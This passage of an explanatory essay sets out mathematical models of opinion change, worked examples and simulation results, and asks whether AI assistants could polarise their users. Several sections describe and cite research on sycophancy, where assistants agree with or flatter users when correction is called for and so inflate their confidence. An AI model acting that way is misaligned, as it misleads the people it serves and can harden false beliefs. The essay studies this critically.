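# Bounded-confidence models of opinion change and whether AI assistants could push their users to extremes

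## Models of opinion change and the worry about AI assistants

Bounded-confidence models are mathematical models of how opinions spread through a group. Each person in the model moves towards other people's opinions only when those opinions are already fairly close to their own. Two teams independently introduced such models in 2000, as Lorenz recounts in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), and modellers have since used them to study when a population comes to agree, splits into camps or drifts to an extreme. There is now a similar worry that AI assistants could push their users to extremes.

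Suppose a town is arguing about a nuclear power station. Most residents are mildly in favour, some are mildly against, and people mostly talk to friends who agree with them. Each resident also consults an AI assistant that tends to agree with them, giving mild supporters reasons for the station and mild opponents reasons against it. Everyone comes away a little firmer in their view, talks to friends who have also become firmer, and consults the assistant again the following week. Could the town end with nearly everyone at one extreme, or with two camps at opposite extremes, even though nobody started with an extreme view?

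ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The paper reports a survey of 249 researchers on how chatbot advice would affect people's choices in 30 decision tasks, and 82.3% expected it to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. The paper's own experiment found the reverse on average, so the worry is not settled. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) applies the concern to whole groups, arguing that if millions of people keep consulting such tools, the answers may slowly shift what counts as reasonable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that assistants could be fitted so closely to each user that people lose the common information public debate relies on. But it also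 cites a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of a language model, which suggests a move towards the middle.

### Sycophancy and personalisation

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter its user, or to agree with or argue for the view the user already holds. Some agreement is proper, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds a subtler form, in which an assistant describes events from its user's political perspective without telling the user that they are right.

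Personalisation means fitting answers to information about a user, whether the user supplied it or the system inferred it from earlier conversations. A system can personalise without agreeing, since knowing about a user can also help it correct them, but in practice personalisation and agreement tend to go together. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

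Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can harden a user's view even without vanity or wishful thinking. A user states a hunch, the assistant returns examples that fit it, and the user counts those examples as independent evidence. The user becomes more confident without learning anything new about the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which an ideally rational reasoner can become more than 99% sure of a falsehood.

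The mathematics of Batista and Griffiths implies that each user grows more confident in their initial hunch, while the average belief in each hypothesis across many users stays exactly where it began. A town of such users would divide roughly in proportion to its starting views rather than converge on one view. But the calculation leaves out conversations between users, which would take place in a real town.

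### Opinions as numbers, influence as a rule

Opinion-dynamics models simulate how people change their opinions through conversation. A modeller represents each person's position on one issue as a number, writes a rule for who takes account of whom and how far opinions then move, applies the rule repeatedly, and looks at the pattern that remains. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues explain in *Opinion dynamics* (2026), a review of the field, that the number can stand for yes or no, or for a step on a survey scale. In bounded-confidence models it is a point on a continuous line, so there is always a position between two differing opinions.

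The simplest rule for such numbers carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. At each step everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, usually including their own:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three people hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna starts at 0.2, Ben at 0.4 and Carla at 1. Anna and Carla each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter to each of the others.

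| Step | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

They converge on 0.5. This differs from the plain average of their starting opinions, about 0.53, because both of the others listen to Ben, so his starting opinion counts for half of the final result and theirs for a quarter each. In general, a person has influence in this model when influential people listen to that person. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains this using the eigenvectors of the weight matrix.

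An average always lies within the range of its inputs, so DeGroot averaging cannot produce an opinion more extreme than the most extreme initial one, however long people talk. But it can move everyone to an extreme if someone already holds that opinion and never changes it. If Carla stays at 1 and gives the others no weight, Ben moves gradually towards her and Anna follows him, until both are at 1. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) gives a two-person example of the same effect, in which one agent stays at 0.3 and the other gives that agent 80% of its weight, so the gap between them shrinks by four fifths at every step.

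In bounded-confidence models, people average only the opinions that lie within a distance ε of their own, called the confidence bound. Under a different family of rules, which Starnini and colleagues call directional updating, a message on the positive side of neutral pushes the listener in the positive direction, even if the listener already holds a stronger view than the message expresses. A sycophantic assistant that repeats a user's opinion therefore leaves that opinion unchanged under averaging but makes it more extreme under directional updating. By choosing between these rules, a modeller may largely determine what the model predicts about agreeable assistants before looking at any evidence on them.

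DeGroot's weights also never change, and the basic bounded-confidence models give everyone the same ε. Real people differ in how different an opinion they will consider, and they learn to trust some sources more and others less. Both simplifications keep the mathematics manageable, but either could be responsible for a striking result.

Lorenz works mainly on a scale from 0 to 1, with neutral at 0.5. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) uses a scale from −1 to 1, with neutral at 0. The second scale is twice as long, so a distance on it must be halved before it is compared with a distance on the first. For example, a confidence bound of 0.4 on the second scale is a bound of 0.2 on the first. A position y on the second scale converts to (y + 1)/2 on the first. As Lorenz points out, the model behaves the same on a longer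 or shorter scale if the confidence bound ε is scaled in proportion.

### Four ways a population can end

Ten people's final opinions can be shown as points on a line from 0 to 1.

- Moderate consensus: all ten stand in a huddle near the middle.
- Extreme consensus: the same huddle, pressed against one wall.
- Polarisation: five people stand towards one end and five towards the other, with an empty stretch between them.
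- Fragmentation: three or more separate knots of people, for instance three near each wall and four in the middle.

Extreme consensus and polarisation are easy to confuse because everyone may hold an extreme opinion in both, so researchers who record only how extreme people have become cannot tell them apart. Starnini and colleagues treat extremeness, meaning distance from neutral, separately from disagreement. When opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1, one measure of disagreement is twice their standard deviation. It is 0 for any perfect consensus, including an extreme one, and 1 when half the population is at each end of the scale. Opinions spread evenly across the scale give about 0.58.

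Researchers use "polarisation" in different senses. Psychologists use "group polarisation" when all members of a group move further in the direction they already favoured, which is nearer to extreme consensus. Conlon and Schwardmann use "polarization" for the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned one way and people who leaned the other. That gap can widen even if everyone stays well away from both extremes.

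### What people mean by a tipping point

A tipping point is a value beyond which the final outcome changes in kind. Researchers use the term for at least three different things, and a result about one is little evidence about the others.

Whether a population reaches consensus or splits can depend on whether a parameter is above or below a critical value. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version of bounded confidence, everyone moves at each step to the average of all opinions within a distance ε of their own, so ε represents their willingness to listen. Lorenz computed the outcomes for a large population whose opinions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. A single consensus forms when ε is about 0.19 or more, but two large groups remain when it is slightly lower. At still lower values, there is a range where consensus returns, though only after a very long time. An AI assistant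 could affect the outcome by making its users more or less willing to take distant views seriously.

The threshold can also lie in the starting opinions, with the rule held constant. Suppose everyone in a close group hears the group's average opinion, on the −1 to 1 scale, and updates directionally. The group moves towards 1 if the average starts at 0.05, and towards −1 if it starts at −0.05. A small push across neutral at the beginning therefore determines which extreme the group approaches, even if whoever gave the push then falls silent. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (Rahmanian, Etesami and colleagues, 2021) describes a tipping point for what it calls a social bubble, beyond which opinions inside the bubble move to an extreme however united or divided the wider population is.

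The best-known sense concerns the size of a committed minority, people who keep promoting one opinion and never change their own. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a model with two opinions, A and B, in which a person may hold either or both. A speaker voices one of the opinions they hold. If the listener already holds it, both keep only that one; if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except the committed few, who hold A. When the committed share is just under about 10%, roughly 65% of a very large population still holds only B. Just above that share, the figure drops to zero. The time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size below the critical share, but only logarithmically above it.

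The 10% figure is widely repeated, but it should not be applied to AI assistants. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when individuals differ in their commitment. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which computer bots made up 15% to 35% of each of ten groups and promoted a new name for something the group had already named. In a model fitted to that setting, the critical mass was about 25%. There may also be no threshold. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), where language models stand in for people, the majority's average opinion rises smoothly as the committed share grows from 5% to 40%. In DeGroot averaging, Carla alone, with any weight greater than zero, eventually brings the others to her opinion.

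An AI assistant is an unusual minority because it is a single source that reaches nearly everybody, so its influence on each person matters more than its share of the population. Raineri and colleagues study two ways of steering a population, committed minorities and broadcasting an opinion to chosen people. For many purposes, broadcasting is the closer comparison to an assistant.

### Where an assistant enters the model

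An assistant can be a fixed voice that holds one opinion on the issue, expresses it to everyone who asks and never changes it, like Carla when she stops listening.

The assistant can also be a mirror, with no opinion of its own, that gives each user back the same view, a stronger version of it or a milder one. Sycophancy and personalisation suggest this role, and it is the assistant's role in the nuclear-station story.

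An AI assistant can also act as an editor, altering the messages people exchange. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, consider tools that polish a user's post or explain someone else's. They show that an assistant's roles can overlap. If the editor moves every message a constant fraction of the way towards one point on the opinion scale, the mathematics is the same as adding an "invisible neighbor" who holds that opinion permanently and influences everyone. A commercial assistant may well combine these roles, giving a stock answer to one question, flattering the user on the next and then rewriting a post.

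An assistant that always expresses the same opinion draws supporters and opponents of the power station towards that opinion, so it could produce an extreme consensus only if the opinion is extreme. An assistant that exaggerates each resident's own view pushes residents further in the direction they already lean. If everyone leans the same way, that could be enough to take the whole town to one extreme. In a divided town, it pushes residents towards both extremes, and a single extreme consensus becomes possible only if conversations between residents bring the smaller camp over to the other side.

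## The Deffuant–Weisbuch model with random and algorithm-chosen meetings

The town's residents talk to each other whether or not they consult an assistant. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model, in which people meet two at a time, is the simplest bounded-confidence model of the effects these conversations can have on their own.

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000) proposed the model in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* while working on a European project about environmental policy for farming. They suggest that two people with distant opinions might not bother to discuss them because they do not understand each other, have conflicting interests, or are under social pressure. The model represents all of these reasons with a single number, the confidence bound ε.

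### The rule for one meeting

At each step the computer picks two people, i and j, at random. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, both change:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + μ[x_j(t) − x_i(t)]

x_j(t+1) = x_j(t) + μ[x_i(t) − x_j(t)]

If two people meet and their opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. Otherwise, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, called the convergence rate. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 both people end up at the midpoint.

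Suppose Anna is now at 0.3, Ben at 0.4 and Carla at 0.7, with ε = 0.32 and μ = 0.5. Ben and Carla are 0.3 apart, which is inside the bound, so if they meet they both move to 0.55. Anna and Carla are 0.4 apart, which is outside the bound, so neither would move however many times they met.

The order of meetings determines whether all three end up agreeing. If Ben meets Carla first, they both move to 0.55, only 0.25 from Anna, and further meetings bring all three together at about 0.47. If Ben meets Anna first, they both move to 0.35. Carla is then 0.35 away from both of them, just outside the confidence bound, so she stays at 0.7 permanently.

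A smaller μ makes such accidents less likely. With μ = 0.1, a first meeting between Anna and Ben moves them only to 0.31 and 0.39, and Ben can still talk to Carla. In large populations μ mostly affects how long everything takes, but it also has some effect on the outcome. Starnini and colleagues explain that when opinions move slowly, people with intermediate views stay in between for longer and draw some people near the ends of the scale into a more central group. When opinions move fast, the intermediate people disappear before they can do this.

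### Meeting one person or hearing everyone

The Hegselmann–Krause model replaces separate meetings with a single average over everyone within the bound:

x_i(t+1) = (1/n_i) Σ_j x_j(t), summed over the n_i people, including i, whose opinions lie within ε of x_i(t)

This is DeGroot averaging with weights that depend on the opinions. Everyone inside the bound gets an equal weight and everyone outside it gets zero, so the weights change as opinions change. Models with fixed weights nearly always end in agreement if people are in sufficient contact, and Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, present this model as a way around that problem. A confidence bound is one possible answer to a question Robert Abelson raised in 1964, when he wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that researchers found in divided communities.

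The same three people end up differently under the two rules.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Final opinions if people meet in pairs, Anna and Ben first | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Final opinions if people meet in pairs, Ben and Carla first | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Final opinions if everyone averages at once | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the last row, Ben hears both women in the first round and stays between them, at 0.47, while Anna moves up to 0.35 and Carla comes down to 0.55. All three are then within ε of each other and agree in the next round. When people meet in pairs, Ben has to move towards one of the women before he has heard the other, which may leave him more than ε away from the other. This helps to explain why the Hegselmann–Krause model reaches consensus at smaller values of ε.

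The pairwise rule is more realistic for private conversations, while the Hegselmann–Krause rule better fits a committee or a forum that everyone reads before forming a new view.

### How many groups remain

Under either rule, opinions stop changing once every two people either hold the same opinion or differ by more than ε. Modellers usually start with a large population whose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count the groups at the end.

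Deffuant and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many groups the Deffuant–Weisbuch model ends with. Each final group draws in people from up to the bound ε on either side, so neighbouring groups sit about 2ε apart and the outermost groups sit about ε from the ends of the scale. On a scale of length 1, n groups take up (n − 1) × 2ε + 2ε = 2nε, so n is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down. A bound of 0.2 gives two groups, and 0.1 gives five. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found that this rule matched simulations of 1,000 people from 250 random starts.

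An even spread of opinions breaks up even though, at first, a chain of people with slightly different opinions connects any two residents. People near the ends of the scale have neighbours on one side only, so their conversations move them inwards and they pile up. A place where opinions are a little denser than around it attracts more people and becomes denser still. The stretches in between empty out, which breaks the chain.

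### Why sources give different consensus thresholds

By the rough count, a single group should form once ε exceeds 0.25. More careful work gives thresholds of about 0.2, 0.27 and 0.5, which are compatible because they apply to different questions or different models.

Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, calculated how the share of people at each opinion changes over time in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. They fixed the confidence bound at 1 and varied the width of the opinion scale, which ran from −Δ to Δ. This is equivalent to a bound of ε = 1/(2Δ) on a scale from 0 to 1.

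When Δ is below 1 (ε above 0.5), everybody ends in one group. As Δ grows past 1, two tiny groups appear near the ends of the scale, but nearly everyone still ends in the central group. At Δ = 1.871 (ε ≈ 0.27), the central group splits into two large ones.

The stragglers are people near the ends of the scale. Someone close to 0 can be influenced only by people below ε, who are themselves moving towards the middle. Most people near 0 meet one of them in time and follow, but a few by chance do not, and they are left behind once the crowd has gathered at 0.5. In Ben-Naim and colleagues' calculations, the minor groups are about 10,000 times smaller than the major ones when the scale is wide compared with the bound. A simulation with a few hundred people may therefore contain no minor groups, and Lorenz notes that early studies left groups of one person out of the count.

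If consensus means that strictly everyone agrees, the threshold for ε is therefore 0.5. Fortunato (2004), in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, ran the model with 10,000 people and recorded how often all of them ended with the same opinion. This practically never happened when ε was below about 0.46, and it always happened above 0.5.

Fortunato gives an argument for this threshold. People with opinions near 0 can interact with people whose opinions are as high as ε, so the lowest group forms at about ε/2, and by symmetry the highest forms at about 1 − ε/2. The distance between them is 1 − ε, which is less than ε whenever ε exceeds 0.5. The two groups can therefore interact and merge at 0.5, where everyone who remains is within ε of them. The argument does not depend on who knows whom, and Fortunato found the same threshold when people could talk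 only to their neighbours on a grid or to their contacts in two kinds of random network.

The Hegselmann–Krause model produces no stragglers, so both questions have the same answer when everyone hears everyone. Lorenz's own figure for the threshold is 0.19, while an earlier calculation he reviews gave about 0.22. He suggests that the difference may come from technical choices, such as whether the computer divides the scale into an odd or an even number of slots. An odd number leaves one slot in the middle, and people who share a slot cannot split up. Fortunato (2005), in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, simulated populations of 5,000 and 10,000 and placed the threshold between 0.195 and 0.202. It rose to 0.5 when each person had only a few contacts, so hearing all contacts at once makes consensus easier only when people have many of them.

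| | Deffuant–Weisbuch | Hegselmann–Krause, everyone in contact | Hegselmann–Krause, few contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant group | about 0.27 | about 0.2 | no separate figure |
| Strictly everyone agrees | 0.5 | about 0.2 | 0.5 |

Lorenz's survey supports both Deffuant–Weisbuch figures.

All these thresholds assume that opinions start out evenly spread over the whole scale, which is true of few real populations. If opinions in a town are evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.7 at the start, they cover only 0.3 of the scale, so a bound of about 0.08 would be enough to produce one dominant group.

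### Why the plain model cannot produce an extreme consensus

Two short proofs limit what the Deffuant–Weisbuch model can do. The first shows that nobody can leave the range of starting opinions. Rearranging the rule for a meeting gives

x_i(t+1) = (1 − μ)x_i(t) + μx_j(t)

Let M be the highest opinion anyone holds before the meeting. Neither x_i nor x_j exceeds M, so the new opinion is at most (1 − μ)M + μM, which equals M. The same reasoning with the lowest opinion shows that nobody can go below it. No single meeting can widen the range of opinions, so no series of meetings can either. The proof doesn't depend on ε or on how the two people came to meet, so it still holds when people have different bounds or when somebody arranges the meetings. It also covers the Hegselmann–Krause model, because people in that model also only average opinions.

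The second proof shows that the population's mean opinion stays constant. If the two people are within the bound, adding the two lines of the rule gives

x_i(t+1) + x_j(t+1) = x_i(t) + x_j(t)

because whatever one person gains the other loses. If they are outside the bound, neither moves. Nobody else moves in either case, so the total stays the same after every meeting, and so does the mean. As *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) points out, this is true for any ε and any μ.

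Unlike the first proof, this one requires both people to move by the same amount. If i listens to j but j ignores i, the total changes by μ(x_j − x_i). The Hegselmann–Krause rule does not guarantee equal moves, and under it the mean opinion of Anna, Ben and Carla fell from 0.467 to 0.456. According to Lorenz, the mean stays constant in that model only if the starting opinions are symmetrical around the mean.

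Together, the proofs show that a population with a mean opinion of 0.5 can reach complete agreement only at 0.5, so a balanced start cannot lead to an extreme consensus. A large majority cannot gather near one end either. If a share p of the population finishes at 0.9 or higher, the mean is at least 0.9p. With a mean of 0.5, p can therefore be at most 56%, and reaching that limit would require everyone else to be at exactly 0. In the nuclear-station town, where most people are mild supporters and the mean is perhaps 0.6, complete agreement would come at 0.6, which is still mild support.

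The model can produce two camps, but they are not very extreme. When the central group first splits in Ben-Naim and colleagues' calculation, the two new groups sit at about 0.3 and 0.7 on the 0 to 1 scale and no longer influence each other.

To get an extreme consensus from a balanced population, a modeller has to add something to the model, such as unequal influence. If some people sway others more than others sway them, perhaps because they have narrower confidence bounds, the mean can drift. It can drift only within the starting range, so at least one person has to hold an extreme opinion from the beginning. A modeller can also let people consider opinions further from their own on one side than on the other. Lorenz reports that this can lead to consensus at more extreme positions in the Hegselmann–Krause model.

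Reinforcement, as in directional updating, can shift the mean opinion and take people beyond their starting range, because two mild supporters can leave a conversation as stronger supporters than either was before. An outside signal can do the same. For example, an assistant with a fixed position pulls the mean towards that position, and can take people beyond their starting range if the position lies outside it.

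In some models that Starnini and colleagues review, people whose opinions are very far apart move further apart when they meet. This repulsion can push people past the most extreme starting opinion. But if both people move by the same amount, the mean opinion doesn't change, at least until someone reaches the end of the scale. Repulsion of this kind leads much more naturally to polarisation than to an extreme consensus.

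So if a model of AI assistants ends in an extreme consensus, one of these additions must have caused it, and the result is only as believable as the evidence for that addition.

### When an algorithm chooses who meets

The example of Anna, Ben and Carla suggests that whoever arranges the meetings could have a lot of power. *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules* (2007) confirms this for larger groups. For each of 250 starting populations, there was a range of ε in which one order of meetings would bring about consensus and another would prevent it. In a large population, an order that forces consensus below the usual threshold is probably so rare that random meetings would almost never produce it, but an algorithm could choose such an order deliberately.

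Real platforms do not plan every meeting, but they do tend to show people content that they will like. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, added this tendency to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. The computer still picks the first person, i, at random. It then picks the second person, j, with probability

p_i(j) = d_ij^(−γ) / Σ_{k≠i} d_ik^(−γ)

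where d_ij is the distance between the opinions of i and j, and γ is the strength of the bias. When γ is 0, everyone is equally likely to be the partner, as in the original model. As γ grows, people with similar opinions meet more often. To avoid dividing by zero, the simulation treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

Anna, at 0.3, is 0.1 from Ben and 0.4 from Carla. With γ = 0 she is equally likely to meet Ben or Carla. With γ = 1 she meets Ben 80% of the time, and with γ = 2 about 94% of the time. With μ = 0.5, the first meeting that changes anyone's opinion decides whether Carla ends up alone. Applied to all three people, the formula gives a 50% chance that she does with γ = 0, about 65% with γ = 1 and about 71% with γ = 2.

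Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 people, any two of whom could meet, with evenly spread starting opinions and μ = 0.5. They averaged 85 runs for each combination of ε and γ. To give small groups little weight in the count of groups, they divided the square of the total population by the sum of the squared group sizes. Two groups of 250 count as 2, while groups of 450 and 50 count as about 1.2.

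The bias increased the number of groups. At ε = 0.35 the original model produces one group, but with the bias, extra groups began to appear once γ reached about 1.3. At ε = 0.32 they began to appear before γ = 1, and by γ = 1.6 the average number of groups was close to two. At ε = 0.2, where the original model already produces two groups, the number rose towards three. Near these transitions the same settings could produce one group in one run and two in the next, so an average of 1.5 may reflect a mix of one-group and two-group runs.

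When Sîrbu and colleagues left a gap around 0.5 in the starting opinions, as if people had already begun to take sides, consensus required a larger ε, and the algorithm's bias raised the required ε further. Smaller populations were also more likely to split.

The effect on time was larger. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings per person before opinions settled grew roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.6 multiplies the time by about 50. Many of the extra meetings are between people who already agree, but these explain only part of the increase, because the number of meetings that changed an opinion grew at about the same rate. The algorithm keeps pairing people whose opinions are already close, so each meeting can change them very little.

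Sîrbu and colleagues then removed the confidence bound by setting ε = 1, so that everyone would listen to anyone they met. The population always reached a single consensus eventually. With a strong bias, though, people rarely met anyone they disagreed with, and many separate groups persisted for so long that the researchers conclude consensus would never arrive in practice.

Despite the word "polarization" in its title, the study measures the number of groups and how long they last. It does not show opinions becoming more extreme, which cannot happen in this model. The two proofs hold for every value of γ because neither depends on how the pair was chosen. An algorithm that only matches people can split a population or keep it split, but it cannot move a balanced population to one end.

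Sîrbu and colleagues also did not estimate γ from any real platform, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet proved a link between algorithmic bias and polarisation. Matching like with like may even protect people from extremes in some circumstances. Starnini and colleagues describe a later study in which the same kind of bias made media sources less able to pull people towards extremes.

### Could a helpful algorithm undo the sorting?

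If matching similar people keeps a population divided, an algorithm could try to reduce the division by matching people who disagree. It would have to choose pairs whose opinions differ by less than the confidence bound ε, because people further apart don't influence each other. When ε is 0.3, for example, a meeting between someone at 0.1 and someone at 0.9 changes neither opinion.

Blex and Yasseri (2020), in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, are much more pessimistic. Their model reverses the assumptions of Sîrbu and colleagues by fixing each person's type, red or green, and letting their connections change. At each step everyone makes a new connection, preferring their own type (homophily), and some older connections lapse. "Fragmentation" here means that the network splits into a red part and a green part, not that three or more opinion groups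 remain.

Blex and Yasseri argue that the separation is complete in the long run, however mild the preference. They then add an algorithm that replaces connections between similar people with connections between dissimilar people, and conclude that no amount of replacement can prevent the separation. If that were right, there would be less hope of repairing a divided network through better recommendations.

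But the proof does not work. In the model, the larger the share of a person's connections that go to the other type, the more likely that person is to choose their own type next. This preference weakens as mixed connections disappear, so people start making mixed connections again. Suppose the chance of choosing one's own type is the square root of the mixed share, which meets all the conditions of the theorem. If 38% of a person's connections are mixed, the next one has a √0.38, or about 62%, chance of being to their own type and a 38% chance of being mixed. If both kinds of connection last equally long, a case that Blex and Yasseri say their result covers, the network can stay at 38% mixed indefinitely.

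People may still undo an algorithm's work by choosing their own company. The model of Sîrbu and colleagues leaves this out, since its people accept whatever partner the algorithm picks. Blex and Yasseri's model leaves out opinion change, so a red person stays just as red after years of talking to green people. Starnini and colleagues describe models that include both changing contacts and directional updating. In one, occasional input from randomly chosen people reduced or prevented polarisation. In another, occasional random connections helped, but too many could lead to radicalisation. An algorithm meant to help therefore seems able to affect polarisation, but how much and in which direction depends on how people respond to those they meet.

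### What ε and the choice of meetings would be in an assistant

When somebody consults an assistant, ε is how far an answer can be from the user's opinion before the user stops taking it seriously. Weisbuch and colleagues interpret this bound as either openness to discussion or uncertainty about one's own view, and an assistant could affect both. It might widen the bound by patiently explaining an opposing argument in terms the user accepts, or narrow it by agreeing with the user and so giving them the unearned confidence that Batista and Griffiths describe.

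A shrinking bound can prevent consensus even when people meet at random. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose bounds started at 0.5 and narrowed as they exchanged opinions and grew more certain. With a fixed bound of 0.5, these people would have agreed. Instead, most of them ended in two groups, at about 0.42 and 0.60, with many outliers. The gap between the groups was much smaller than the starting bound, but their members had become too certain to be influenced by the other group.

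The choice of meetings corresponds to which sources the assistant cites, whose arguments it summarises and which examples it gives. An assistant that favours material close to the user's view behaves like the algorithm with a large γ. In principle, researchers could estimate γ by comparing the positions an assistant presents to users of different opinions with the full range it could have presented. The simulation without a confidence bound suggests that the assistant's choice of material deserves as much attention as the user's openness, because simulated people who would listen to anyone still took extremely long to agree when they heard mostly from people like themselves.

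In the model, both Ben and Carla move when they meet. When an assistant shows Ben an article that Carla wrote, only Ben moves, so the second proof no longer applies. If Ben is at 0.4, the article is at 0.6 and μ is 0.5, Ben moves to 0.5 and nobody moves down to compensate. Such shifts would roughly cancel out across a balanced population with balanced sources. But if most of the available writing leans one way, users could drift in that direction even if the assistant had no opinion of its own. The first proof still applies, so averaging cannot take users beyond the most extreme position that they or their sources hold.

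## Confident extremists in the relative agreement model

A balanced population cannot reach an extreme consensus under the plain Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, because both people in a meeting always move by the same amount. In *How can extremism prevail?*, Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) asked how a view that most people regard as extreme can become the norm. Their relative agreement model lets the two people move by different amounts. It gives each person their own uncertainty, which conversations can change, and places a small number of very certain people at both ends of the scale.

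### Opinions with a margin around them

Opinions in the model range from −1 to 1. Each person has an opinion x and an uncertainty u, and finds any opinion between x − u and x + u acceptable. This range is the person's opinion segment. For example, someone with an opinion of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a segment from −0.3 to 0.7.

When person i speaks to person j, the effect on j depends on how far their segments overlap:

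h_ij = (the lower of the two segments' upper ends) − (the higher of their lower ends)

The agreement is this overlap minus the part of i's segment that lies outside it, which comes to 2(h_ij − u_i). Dividing by the length of i's segment, 2u_i, gives the relative agreement, h_ij/u_i − 1. If h_ij is greater than u_i, both j's opinion and j's uncertainty move towards i's:

x_j(t+1) = x_j(t) + μ(h_ij/u_i − 1)[x_i(t) − x_j(t)]

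u_j(t+1) = u_j(t) + μ(h_ij/u_i − 1)[u_i(t) − u_j(t)]

If the overlap is smaller, j ignores i. Swapping the roles gives j's effect on i, which can be very different because each calculation divides by the speaker's uncertainty.

A very certain speaker has a short segment, which fits easily inside a listener's long one. When it does, the relative agreement is 1, its maximum, and the listener moves the full fraction μ of the gap between their opinions. A speaker whose uncertainty is more than twice the listener's has no effect. Between two people with the same uncertainty u and opinions a distance d apart, the relative agreement is 1 − d/u, so the influence falls to zero as d approaches u. Under the plain rule, people move furthest toward opinions just inside their bound and ignore those just outside it, which Deffuant and colleagues thought hard to justify psychologically.

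If the speaker is at least as certain as the listener, the listener responds only when the speaker's opinion is less than u_j from their own. The uncertainty u therefore plays the same role as the confidence bound ε, except that it varies between people and over time. An uncertainty of 1.4 on this scale corresponds to a bound of 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### One meeting with an extremist

Suppose an extremist at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1 meets a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4, and μ = 0.5. The extremist's segment runs from 0.8 to 1.0 and the moderate's from −1.4 to 1.4, so they overlap by 0.2.

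For the extremist's effect on the moderate, the relative agreement is 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1. The moderate's opinion moves halfway to the extremist's, to 0.45, and the moderate's uncertainty also falls halfway to the extremist's, from 1.4 to 0.75. The extremist does not move, because the overlap of 0.2 is far less than the moderate's uncertainty of 1.4.

The meeting also changes who can influence the moderate next. Before it, an equally certain extremist at −0.9 could have pulled the moderate the other way. Afterwards the moderate's segment runs from −0.3 to 1.2, so that extremist no longer has any influence. Other moderates can do little to reverse the change. One at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4 would pull the first moderate back by less than 0.02, while a second meeting with the first extremist would move the first moderate to about 0.68.

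If the moderate's uncertainty had started at 0.4, their segment would have ended at 0.4, well short of the extremist's, and neither agent would have changed.

### Three outcomes

Deffuant and colleagues gave 200 simulated people random opinions between −1 and 1. They assigned an uncertainty of 0.1 to the people with the most extreme opinions, in equal numbers at each end, and the same larger uncertainty to everyone else. The table shows four runs, all with μ = 0.5.

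| Moderates' uncertainty | Extremists' share of the population | What happened to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% stayed moderate |
| 1.2 | 25% | 56% went to the negative extreme and 43% to the positive |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% went to the negative extreme |
| 1.4 | 10% | all but one stayed moderate |

The last two runs use the same parameters and differ only in the random starting opinions and the order of meetings. The consensus at one extreme surprised the researchers because both ends had the same number of extremists.

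To map the outcomes, they recorded the share of moderates who ended at the positive extreme, p₊, and at the negative extreme, p₋, and calculated

y = p₊² + p₋²

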